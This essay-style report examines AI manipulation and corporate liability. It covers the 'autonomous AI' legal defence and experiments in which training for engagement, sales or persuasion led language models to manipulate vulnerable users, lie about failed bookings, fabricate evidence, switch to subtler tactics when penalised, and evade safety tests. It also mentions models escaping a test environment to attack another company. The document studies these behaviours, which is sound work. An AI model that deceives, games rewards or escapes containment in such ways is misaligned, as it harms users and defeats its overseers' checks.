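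Whether an influence did harm depends on what would have happened without it. People's tastes and moods change anyway, often for the better, so comparing a user with her earlier self proves little. People also disagree about whether manipulation must be harmful. A form that makes people organ donors unless they opt out raises registrations because many people leave the default in place, and some would call that beneficial manipulation.

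### Four cases

Suppose a chatbot for people who want to quit smoking accurately describes, in painful detail, what lung cancer would do to a user's family. She can see that it is trying to frighten her, so the influence is not hidden. Her fear fits the danger, so Noggle would find no mistake. For Klenk, whether the message is manipulative depends on why the designers chose it. If they would have chosen it whether or not it showed her a reason to quit, it is manipulative, even though it did show her one. This is awkward because the same words could be manipulation from one company and persuasion from another. A better test of persuasion is whether the appeal leaves the person more able to judge for herself. An accurate appeal can fail this test, as when someone in Carroll and colleagues' example tells a traveller about real, recent plane crashes to keep him from boarding.

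Another user asks her AI companion to praise her poems whatever they are like. She knows she asked for the flattery, and if she treats it as a game, it doesn't mislead her. This is sycophancy, a tendency to agree or flatter at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, but she has consented to the inaccuracy. If she forgets the arrangement after some months and asks whether to give up her job to write, however, the same praise would mislead her about an important decision that her consent didn't cover. Sycophancy is a pattern in what a model says, and it becomes manipulation when it distorts a judgement the user is trying to make, which an unrequested "great question" at the start of a reply seldom does.

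The definitions differ most on recommenders that make their users more predictable. Carroll and colleagues note that a recommender can have an incentive to do this, because predictable users are easier to keep engaged. Suppose a video service gradually narrows a viewer's tastes to cookery and boxing. He does not notice, so the influence is hidden, though perhaps nobody intended it. Under Klenk's definition, the company manipulated him if it wanted his attention and did not care how it got it. Under Noggle's, which requires a mistake, manipulation is harder to establish because the man really does like boxing now. Some researchers would count any significant change in preferences as manipulation, but then a program that gets a child interested in mathematics would also count. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they would like to spend on a service next month, and later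 asking whether they approve of how they have changed.

Habit-forming design differs from manipulation, although the same product may contain both. A meditation app's daily reminder, for example, can openly build a habit that the user wants. By Klenk's test, the reminder is manipulative if the designers would have sent it purely for engagement, whether or not it reminded people why they wanted to meditate, and acceptable if they chose it because it does. Habits such as smoking can also harm people who fully understand them. Habit-forming design becomes manipulation when it also interferes with the decision to stop, for instance by making a viewer feel obliged to finish a long series.

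An AI sales assistant tells a customer that a coat is waterproof when it is not, and she buys it. Deception, in the usual sense, requires a speaker who intends to make someone believe what the speaker thinks is false, and the assistant may simply have been wrong. Read literally, Noggle's 2025 definition would count any false answer that someone believes as manipulation, which is too broad. A few thousand answers could settle whether this was plain error, though one cannot. An assistant that is merely inaccurate should invent drawbacks as well as advantages. If it mostly invents advantages, and does so more often after the company has tuned it for sales, then it has learned to influence customers. The comparison with the untuned version matters because a model could have picked up the slant from product descriptions, which are full of praise.

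### Choosing a definition for a purpose

An auditor who reads transcripts needs a definition of manipulation that depends on how the influence works. The definition has to include influence that undermines a person's informed judgement without completely bypassing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that if manipulation had to bypass rational deliberation completely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, none of Irving's tactics would qualify. The hurt goodbye undermines the user's judgement by making her weigh her sleep against suffering that does not exist. De Freitas and colleagues could count such replies in companion apps without knowing what anyone intended.

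Klenk's definition is better suited to judging the company, because it depends on what the people who chose the method cared about. Even if the hidden-influence view is wrong as a general definition, it helps decide what to tell users, because people can resist an influence more easily when they know its purpose. Engineers can use the incentive diagram before training and the test of intent afterwards. If they penalise a companion for acting hurt when users say goodbye, it will probably stop if the behaviour is only a habit, but if it is planning to keep people talking, it may find another way.

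### The system's intent and the company's

We cannot infer what a company intended from functional intent in its AI system, and the absence of functional intent excuses nobody. If a company instructs its AI companion to make users feel guilty for leaving, the company intends the manipulation even if the model merely follows the instruction. Another company might reward conversation length in good faith and end up with a model that plans how to stop people leaving. Its engineers may have been careless, but they did not intend what the model does.

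Experiments on the model and studies of its internal workings can provide evidence of the system's intent. Evidence of the company's intent includes its choice of metric, its internal messages, its test results and its response to those results. The company's intent can also change without any change to the model. Once a manager has read the system's hurt goodbyes and kept them because they lengthen conversations, the company intends the manipulation.

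## The defence that the system acted on its own

A company that has never read its companion's goodbyes can still say that the app came up with them by itself. At its strongest, this autonomous-AI defence has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The system learned the harmful behaviour in training.
2. Nobody chose that behaviour.
3. Nobody at the company could reasonably have foreseen it.
4. People answer only for what they chose or could reasonably have foreseen.
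5. So the company does not answer for it.

"We never programmed it to do that" covers only premises 1 and 2, but the argument also needs premise 3. Once the company adds that premise, the fact that the companion learned to plead matters only as evidence that the pleading was hard to foresee. A ladder maker could offer the same excuse for a hidden crack that no inspection would have found, without claiming that the ladder acted on its own. Premise 4 is a rule about blame, so the defence does not affect strict liability or the duty to repair the product.

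Another version of the defence treats the system as a separate actor between the company and the user. If a stranger cuts the brake cables of a parked car, the driver who then hits someone can usually blame the stranger. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, describes the legal rule that an independent cause can break the chain between a defendant's conduct and an injury. To use that rule, the company has to show that its AI system is an independent cause, like the stranger, rather than part of the product, like the brakes.

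### Four other defences

A company that says its product has no defect disputes the word "harmful" in premise 1. It might call the companion's hurt goodbye an affectionate touch that most users enjoy. A company that denies causation also disputes premise 1, which assumes that the learned behaviour did the harm. It may admit that the companion pleads with people but say that this user would have stayed up anyway. A company that claims misuse disputes premise 2, because it says the user chose the behaviour, perhaps by asking for a jealous boyfriend.

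The protected-speech defence relies on the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that protects free speech. If the company claims the companion's words as its own expression, it gives up premise 2, since it can hardly also deny that the words are its own. It can avoid this by relying on the users' right to hear the words, which does not depend on who chose them. The company would then be disputing an assumption behind premise 4, that a company which did choose the words would be liable for the harm they caused.

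### An airline and its chatbot

Air Canada made the best-known attempt to treat a chatbot as a separate actor. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue, but it linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for a total of 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied in time. Air Canada refused the refund, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

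Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this a remarkable submission. He held that the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website and that it made no difference whether information came from a static page or a chatbot. He also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay 812.02 dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

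The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's summary of an argument that Air Canada had barely made, though people now often quote it as the airline's own words. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), for example, reproduces a BBC report that attributes it to Air Canada. The argument had little to do with AI. As Rivers records it, it covered human staff as well as the chatbot, so it would also have excused the airline for a wrong answer from someone in its call centre.

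The case concerned wrong information from a deployer's chatbot, not manipulation. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so Rivers never had to consider whether it had learned its answer or an employee had written it. The airline also did not claim that the error was unforeseeable. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list on private law, called it a low-level decision that analyses the problem rather superficially. The decision does support the modest point that a company cannot provide a chatbot to its customers and then treat it as a separate party.

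The companion's user would probably need a different kind of claim. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a misleading statement, reasonable reliance on it, and a loss. The line about sitting in the dark is misleading enough, but the user lost half an hour of sleep, which is much harder to value in money than an air ticket.

### What California forbids

California ruled out the separate-actor argument by statute before its courts had tested it. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code and took effect on 1 January 2026. In a lawsuit over harm allegedly caused by AI, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". In the companion case, the rule would apply to both the AI firm that developed the model and the small company that modified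 it and put it into an app.

An earlier version of the bill contained nothing beyond that. TechNet, a network of technology executives, and the California Chamber of Commerce wrote jointly that they understood the aim but feared that courts might exclude any evidence about an AI system, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other parties. TechNet also warned that the bill would create strict liability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee answered that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their case and that defendants could still present evidence against it.

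The Senate then added a subdivision that addresses the same three worries. Defendants keep every other affirmative defence, meaning a defence that can defeat a claim even if the plaintiff's allegations are true. They may also present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to the governor from one of the bill's sponsors, reports that the amendments removed the opposition. The final votes were 38–0 in the Senate and 78–0 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

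The same evidence will sometimes be allowed for one purpose and banned for another. The companion company may not tell a jury that the app, rather than the company, caused the harm. But if nobody asked for the pleas and no one in the industry had seen a model learn them, the company may call an engineer to say so, because this bears on foreseeability. The judge would have to stop jurors from using the testimony to support the banned argument.

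The California Assembly analysis does not keep this distinction clear. It describes defendants who argue that an AI system acted unforeseeably, and calls that "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose", although the amended bill plainly allows evidence about foreseeability. The statute's text should carry more weight than the analysis. Baker Botts' *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*, a law firm's note to clients, agrees that the Act does not create strict liability and advises companies to keep records of their testing and monitoring. In effect, AB 316 stops premises 1 and 2 from serving as a defence by themselves and leaves premise 3 for the trial. No court ruling applying the section seems to have been reported in 2026, though trial judges settle many such questions in unpublished orders.

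### A real separate entity

Officials in Delaware want to test something close to the entity that Rivers found remarkable. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) describe an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, run day to day by an AI agent. Both promote the plan. Nay runs the company that leads the project, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state. An AIC could own property, and people could sue it. Its owner would have to keep it adequately funded, and would be liable for its debts only if the owner failed to do so or used it for fraud or a wilful violation of the law.

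The lawyer who drafted the bill told Spotlight Delaware (2026) that this shield is the incentive to take part. Legislators will not consider the bill before 2027.

An AIC would at least have some money to pay damages, unlike Air Canada's chatbot. But an owner who ran a companion app through an AIC would hardly need to argue that the AI acted on its own, because users with claims against the AIC could normally collect only from its funds. If the app did a little harm to each of a million users, those funds might cover only a small part of the damages. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez say that consumer-protection law would apply in full. However, Spotlight Delaware reports that applicants could ask for an exemption from any Delaware regulation or code provision, so it is uncertain how much protection users would keep.

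### Agency laundering

"Nobody programmed it" can be true and still mislead. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2019), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, compare some uses of automated systems to money laundering, in which criminals mix illegal cash with honest takings to hide where it came from. On their definition, a person or company launders its agency if it meets five conditions:

1. It is morally responsible for some matter.
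2. It gives another process, person or body a causal part in that matter.
3. It credits that other party with a morally relevant quality, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. It thereby obscures how far it caused the result itself.
5. It therefore fails to give an adequate account of what happened.

Their first example does not involve technology. The head of a university department wants to abolish a subject, so she appoints a committee that she knows will abolish it. When colleagues complain, she says that the committee decided. If she had appointed the same committee because she believes in democratic government, she would not have laundered anything, even if the result were the same, because she would have had to explain only the appointment.

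In 2017 reporters from ProPublica found that Facebook let advertisers target users in a category called "Jew hater", which its algorithms had built from what people wrote in their profiles. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, replied that the company "never intended or anticipated this functionality being used this way". Rubel and colleagues accept that this was true but still call the reply laundering. Facebook had chosen to sell narrowly targeted advertising with as little human checking as possible, and the reply shifted attention from that choice to the algorithm.

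Laundering is a different wrong from manipulation. Uber's app reminded drivers who were about to stop work that they were close to an earnings goal, and some drivers called this manipulative. Rubel and colleagues find no laundering there, because Uber admitted what it was doing. They do find laundering in Uber's forecasts of higher fares at busy times. The forecasts brought out more drivers, which made the higher fares less likely, yet the company's chief executive said the market set the price. The companion company could similarly say that its users taught the app to plead, since it learned from their chats. That would be partly true, but it would hide who decided to reward long conversations.

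A company that says "we did not choose this" is not always laundering. Rubel and colleagues come close to saying it always is when they imagine a toy that learns to move around and injures a child. They would call it laundering if the maker replied that machine learning is opaque and that it could not have anticipated the injury. That goes too far, because the reply obscures nothing if the injury really was unforeseeable. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether genuine responsibility gaps exist, and in a note they tie a company's responsibility to what it could reasonably have found out.

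Whether the excuse is honest depends largely on what the company discloses with it. OpenAI said it had not intended ChatGPT's flattery or its goblins, but it explained which rewards it thought had produced them. If the companion company discloses its metric, its tests and the date it first noticed the pleas, the user can judge premise 3 for herself. If it says only that the app learned to plead on its own, she can't, and the company has laundered its agency even if the statement is true.

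The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury uses the term "moral outsourcing" for the habit of blaming a technology instead of the people who made or used it. The term is broader than "agency laundering", which applies only to people who owe an account of what happened. Anyone can engage in moral outsourcing, including workers who are angry with machines for taking their jobs rather than with the employers who bought the machines.

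### How often companies use the defence

Companies seem to rarely use this defence in its pure form in court. In June 2025 the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it, and cited Air Canada as one that had tried. That September the California Assembly called the defence legally untested. Defendants in AI cases had instead relied on free speech, on Section 230 (a federal law that shields online services from liability for other people's content), or on gaps in the plaintiff's case. Baker Botts claims that some AI developers have tried the defence, but the only case it names is Air Canada's, where the airline had deployed the AI, not developed it. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, describes an initial dispute over immunity, followed by the usual disputes about duty, injury and causation.

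Defence lawyers have good reasons to prefer an immunity defence. If it succeeds, it can end a case before the company has to hand over its training records. A company that argues its AI acted on its own gives the plaintiff a reason to ask for those records and concedes that the product did harm.

Softer versions of this defence are easier to find outside court, as in Sandberg's statement about Facebook. According to the Children's Advocacy Institute, an advocacy group, a chatbot from Glimpse AI, an AI companion company, urged a user to kill himself. When a researcher complained, the company refused to intervene and described moderation as "censorship" of its AI's "language and thoughts". If this account is accurate, few companies have come closer to treating a chatbot as a separate person, though the word "censorship" came from the speech defence.

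Plaintiffs can dispute premise 2. The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google for defamation in Delaware over false accusations by one of its chatbots, and he alleges that the company deliberately built in a bias against him. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the judge let the case go ahead in July 2026, relying on ordinary defamation precedents.

Premise 3 has been at issue in a recent dispute about hacking rather than manipulation. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote afterwards that AI agents without proper safeguards could now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". This resembles the autonomous-AI defence, but by mentioning safeguards OpenAI also drew attention to the people who should have provided them. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building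 AI* (2026) reports that when the state sued in November, its attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI had chosen to test the models. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports the company's reply that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That reply may help the state, because OpenAI would struggle to call the problem unforeseeable if the labs had identified it before July.

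## Why optimising for engagement or sales can produce manipulation

Whether a company could have foreseen that its AI companion would learn to plead with users depends partly on how readily training for engagement or sales produces manipulation. Since late 2024, several groups of researchers have trained language models to win approval, make sales or persuade people. Manipulation or deception became more common in most of these experiments but not all, and a few of the headline figures are weaker evidence than they appear to be.

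*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) uses the term "feedback gaming" for raising a score by influencing the people who give it instead of serving them better. Training based only on the score reinforces both behaviours.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose the companion company adds a thumbs-up button and trains its app on users' approval. Two users in a hundred are easily swayed. Honest replies win approval from 70% of ordinary users but only 30% of the easily swayed, who don't like being told to go to bed. Manipulative replies win approval from only 40% of ordinary users but 90% of the easily swayed. These made-up numbers illustrate how a small minority can shape what a system learns.

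| Policy | Approval from ordinary users (98%) | Approval from easily swayed users (2%) | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 70% | 30% | 69.2% |
| Manipulates everyone | 40% | 90% | 41.0% |
| Manipulates only the easily swayed | 70% | 90% | 70.4% |

Being honest with everyone gives an average score of 0.98 × 70% + 0.02 × 30% = 69.2%. Manipulating everyone does far worse, so a company that compared only these two policies would conclude that manipulation doesn't raise the score. But an app scores highest when it is honest with most people and manipulates the few people it works on.

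Training can produce that policy even if nobody thought of it. Suppose that at first one reply in a hundred is manipulative, whoever the user is. In each round, the company trains the model to imitate the replies that won approval. With easily swayed users, a manipulative reply is three times as likely to win approval as an honest one, so each round triples the odds of manipulation. After five rounds, 71% of the replies to these users are manipulative. With ordinary users, the odds shrink by more than 40% each round, and after five rounds fewer than one reply in a thousand is manipulative.

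The company's dashboard would show approval rising from 69.2% to 70.4%. The company would need about 11,000 ratings of each version to distinguish such a small gap from chance, and would then take it for an improvement. A reviewer who read a hundred random conversations would come across about two with easily swayed users. Those users now approve three times as often as before, so they are unlikely to complain.

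### When manipulation pays

This outcome depends on four conditions:

1. People sometimes give a good score to something that serves them badly.
2. Training comes across the harmful behaviour often enough to reinforce it.
3. The system can recognise the people on whom the behaviour works.
4. Other pressures in training, such as penalties for harmful replies, are weaker than the reward.

An AI system can learn to manipulate people even when it is trained on their real behaviour. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) argues that a video recommender is less likely to exploit flaws in its reward if it learns from what users actually do instead of from a reward model's predictions. This is right when the flaw is a prediction error. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes such an error at Meta, which spent more than a year tuning AI characters for engagement. The reward model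 rated version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, but real users who talked to version 12 engaged 2.9% less deeply. However, if an AI character makes a user feel too guilty to leave, the user does stay, so even accurate feedback rewards the guilt trip.

Training can only reinforce replies the model already sometimes produces. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a version of this for flattery and agreement, which training increases when they are more common among the model's high-scoring replies than among its replies overall. In the example, manipulative replies start as 1% of what easily swayed users receive but make up 2.9% of what they approve of. Models trained on human writing already produce plenty of manipulative replies for training to reinforce.

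A system can gain approval through manipulation even when it is unsure which users are easily swayed. A manipulative reply gains 60 points of approval with an easily swayed user and loses 30 with an ordinary one, so it raises expected approval whenever the chance that the user is easily swayed is above one in three. Only one user in fifty is easily swayed, so the system needs a cue about 25 times as common among those users as among everyone else. A companion app that remembers months of what a user has confided may well have one. If the system could not tell its users apart, manipulation would lower average approval, and training would eliminate it. Some tactics need no such cue because they work on most people, as a false warning that a coat is the last in stock probably does.

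The penalty for manipulation has to outweigh the average gain from it. Suppose a safety check catches one manipulative reply in four, and manipulating an easily swayed user gains the model 0.6 thumbs-up on average. For honesty to be the better policy with that user, a quarter of the penalty must exceed 0.6, so the penalty for each catch must be more than 2.4 thumbs-up. If the check misses a subtler tactic nine times in ten, the penalty must be more than 6. A penalty that stops crude manipulation can therefore still leave subtle manipulation with a higher average reward than honesty.

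### Training on simulated ratings

The experimental evidence for targeted manipulation in language models dates back to November 2024, when Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers used KTO, a training method that needs only a thumbs up or thumbs down for each conversation, and repeated the cycle of conversation, rating and training many times.

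In one of the researchers' four settings, users of a therapy chatbot described an urge to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and approved when the chatbot supported it. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging them to act on the urge and even advising them how. In another, users asked about politics, and the model learned to agree with them however extreme their views were. In a third, users were wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave better ratings afterwards, so the model learned to leave out the risks.

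In the booking setting, a user asked the chatbot to buy a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users reacted badly when told about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to carry on as if nothing had gone wrong.

The 2% in the calculation above comes from a version of the therapy setting in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. Short background notes included hints that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and described the others as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful urges in the 2% but still gave everyone else sensible advice. It could do this even when the notes did not identify the gullible users, as long as the two groups could be told apart in some other way.

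Standard safety tests mostly failed to detect the change. On published tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the harmful models often scored about the same as the original, and there was no difference when only 2% of users had rewarded harm. General tests seldom contain the cue that triggers the behaviour, which may explain why they missed it. Williams and colleagues had more success having another language model judge conversations from the training settings, but it also failed to detect the subtler tactics.

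Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting but improved the test scores, which could mislead a company into thinking it had fixed the problem. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, another language model, remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about tickets and began to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users might never work out why the chatbot had discouraged them, whereas they would soon have discovered a lie about tickets.

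When Williams and colleagues let a trained model reason in private before it answered, the reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and often included deceiving users for their own benefit as an option. This could be evidence of the functional intent that Carroll and colleagues describe, but a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from what they saw.

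### How much simulated users can show

These experiments used only simulated users, and the researchers told them how to react, so the results cannot show how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to steal. They show what training does if such people exist and the system can identify them. Williams and colleagues admit that their setting about first-time risks is unrealistic, but argue more generally that even a tiny minority of such users would be enough. The booking setting needs less of this defence because it doesn't require users to have any special weakness. They simply cannot mark the system down for lying about an error they cannot see.

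Real ratings are also much scarcer than simulated ones. Han and colleagues found that about one reply in a thousand on Meta AI gets a heart. At that rate, if a chatbot sends a million replies, about 20,000 go to a 2% minority, and only about 20 of those would get a heart. A small company might never collect enough ratings for its chatbot to learn a pattern specific to that minority. Data on conversation length is not scarce in this way, because the server records it for every user.

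The experiments were also short. The model earned its reward over one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten, harmful behaviour did not clearly increase, which they attribute to unstable training. We can infer little from this result about an AI companion that influences someone's feelings over several months.

Other evidence makes the simulation results more believable. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights learned similar behaviour. Williams and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wen and others in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about whether answers were correct. In OpenAI's view, thumbs-up ratings from real users contributed to the flattering GPT-4o update. Companies may also soon train their products with simulated users. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) presents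 a program, built from the logs of 2.5 million people on a real platform, that predicts likes, shares, dislikes and comments. Such a simulator should resemble real users more closely than a language model playing a user does, but it would also reproduce whatever weaknesses the logs contain.

### Competing for customers, voters and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested competition instead of ratings. They gave a language model a product description, a politician's biography or a news article and asked for a sales pitch, a campaign speech or a social media post that stayed faithful to the source. The model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, picked the one they preferred and gave their reasons. The researchers then trained the model on the more popular version. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the reasons.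 They used both methods on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The abstract of "Moloch's Bargain: Emergent Misalignment When LLMs Compete for Audiences" reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, and a 7.5% boost in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. Only the social media figures come from the same model and training method. The 6.3% sales gain comes from Llama trained on choices alone, for which deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise comes from Llama trained with text feedback. The 4.9% vote gain also comes from Llama with text feedback, but the rises in disinformation and populist rhetoric come from Qwen trained on choices alone, which gained only 2.4 points. Each gain is the number of points by which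 the trained model's win rate against the untrained one exceeded 50%, not a measure of actual sales or votes.

With the figures matched, and with absolute rates in place of relative ones, the results look more modest:

| Setting and what the judge flagged | Model | Training | Win rate against untrained model | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | Choices alone | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
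| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | Choices alone | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | Text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | Choices alone | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | Text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

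Llama's 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. GPT-4o judged the messages three times. In two runs it flagged 2.54% of the pitches both before and after training, so the whole rise comes from the other run. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more than half when it trained on choices alone, but its pitches sold no better. That result fits poorly with the idea that a company trades honesty for sales.

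The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation was much larger and hardly varied between runs. But the same training made Llama's posts more popular and less likely to contain disinformation. The judge also counted any number that was not in the source as disinformation. One post, for example, gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78, which is a real error but far less serious than a propaganda campaign.

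The simulated audience also affected the results. Its members came from short character sketches, such as one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou replaced the characters with plain lists of age, sex, education, income and location, misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18.0% on average and populist language by 19.3%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell by 5.7%.

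In one test with real people, 38 raters compared pitches for 49 products and chose the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. This shows that training on simulated customers can make a model better at selling to real ones, but not that deception caused the improvement. The raters only said which description would make them more likely to buy. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.60%, about one of the 49 trained pitches would have been misleading, so the model must have won most of its extra choices in ways the judge did not flag.

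### Later experiments on persuasion

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger result for conversion, using a courtroom game based on records of 1,221 trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and a larger one played a juror. The prosecutor had three turns to persuade the juror to convict, using only the evidence on record. Because the evidence was fixed, the researchers could tell when the prosecutor made something up. The prosecutor's reward was essentially the change in the juror's estimated probability of conviction, which is close to how a company would score a sales assistant.

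A stubborn juror began each trial at 10%. The smaller of two prosecutor models raised this by an average of 49 points before training and 86 points after 100 training steps. The number of claims it made up rose from about one per trial to more than six. Training against a stubborn juror led the model to use false information in nearly every trial, compared with 73% of trials when the juror began undecided. The trained models also made up more claims when they tried to sell a house or give nutrition advice, which they had not been trained to do. The researchers counted 11 tactics as misaligned, including threats, false promises and posing as an authority, and the average number of these in a trial rose by more than 25%.

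Wei and colleagues also found that false information, misrepresentation and pressure to change belief were among the tactics associated with the largest changes in the juror's view, but so were logical arguments. The reward did not depend on which of these tactics the prosecutor used. The trained prosecutors also became worse at recognising their own inventions as false when the researchers asked about them, so at least some of the fabrication was probably confusion rather than a plan to deceive.

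The game is still quite unlike a shop, because the juror could not call a witness or look anything up, whereas a customer can read reviews and return a coat that leaks. The game also used small models, and a large language model did the judging. But it avoids one weakness of the earlier work, since nobody told the juror to reward lies.

Other results are less clear. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, trained a model to persuade a buyer to view a house. They measured deception by how far the buyer's beliefs about the house ended up from the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training only for success at the task left deception almost unchanged, at 0.44 compared with 0.42 for the untrained model. This appears to contradict the courtroom result, but the training also reduced the model's success score from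 0.52 to 0.40, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a model would learn from successful training for persuasion.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites an earlier finding that stronger training of Claude 2 on predicted human preferences increased some sycophantic features, though others may have stayed the same or declined. The paper itself tested what happens when one language model writes the standards used to score another, and it does not claim that all training of this kind produces sycophancy.

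Nie and colleagues studied engagement on a much larger scale, among millions of people who chatted with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight models that Meta released between August 2024 and April 2025 raised engagement, by up to 19.4% on the measure of depth. The main reward came from trained annotators who ranked replies by how engaging they were. The engineers used predictions of whether a user would continue or give a thumbs-up only to select training examples. The characters also became much better at following instructions over this period, which is a legitimate reason to enjoy talking to them. The team's list of the most important features of replies to monitor includes length, emojis, positive tone, preachiness and needless refusals. None of these would reveal whether a character made people feel guilty for leaving, so the gains could have come from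 a good product, manipulation, or some of each.

### Training against deception

Developers can also change what they reward. Abdulhai and colleagues trained the house seller both to succeed and to keep the buyer's beliefs close to the truth. Its deception score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for a standard version of the same model that its maker had tuned to follow instructions. They describe this as a 77.6% reduction without significant loss of performance. But its success score was also about a quarter lower, at 0.40 instead of 0.53, although results varied widely between conversations. That difference would probably matter to a company paid by the sale. Fine-tuning the model on a filtered set of dialogues reduced deception to 0.25 and kept the success score at 0.52, so businesses may prefer that method.

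The courtroom experiments suggest that a company has to keep discouraging manipulation throughout training. Wei and colleagues first told the model playing the prosecutor which tactics were acceptable and trained it on examples of honest persuasion. This reduced misconduct at the start, but much of the benefit wore off once the model began to learn from the juror's reactions alone. In its private reasoning, the model sometimes correctly listed the forbidden tactics just before using them. Training it to spot invented evidence made it nearly perfect at that task but hardly reduced how often it cheated.

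Penalties worked better. When the prosecutor lost part of its reward for each misaligned tactic, the number of such tactics fell by between 55% and 72%, depending on the model and its earlier training. Threats and pressure declined more than falsehoods did. The prosecutors still became 26% to 49% more persuasive, whereas training without penalties had made the smaller model about 75% more persuasive and more than doubled the persuasiveness of the larger one. The same language model imposed the penalties and counted the remaining misaligned tactics, so the true reduction may be smaller if the prosecutors moved to tactics it could not recognise. The booking chatbot did something similar when Williams and colleagues filtered out its lies.

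A company that penalised its AI companion for acting hurt when users say goodbye would therefore also need to check regularly for other ways the companion keeps users talking, and would have to accept shorter conversations. These experiments give little support to a company's claim that it could do nothing, but they also don't show that a penalty would remove the behaviour completely.

### How predictable the result is

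When the four conditions hold, a company should expect training for engagement or sales to push a system towards manipulation, even though it cannot know which tactic the system will find or how often it will use it. The evidence supports this claim much better than the broader claim that every system trained this way will manipulate people. Against the broader claim, Llama's social media posts became less misleading, and Meta's characters gained users while they became better at following instructions.

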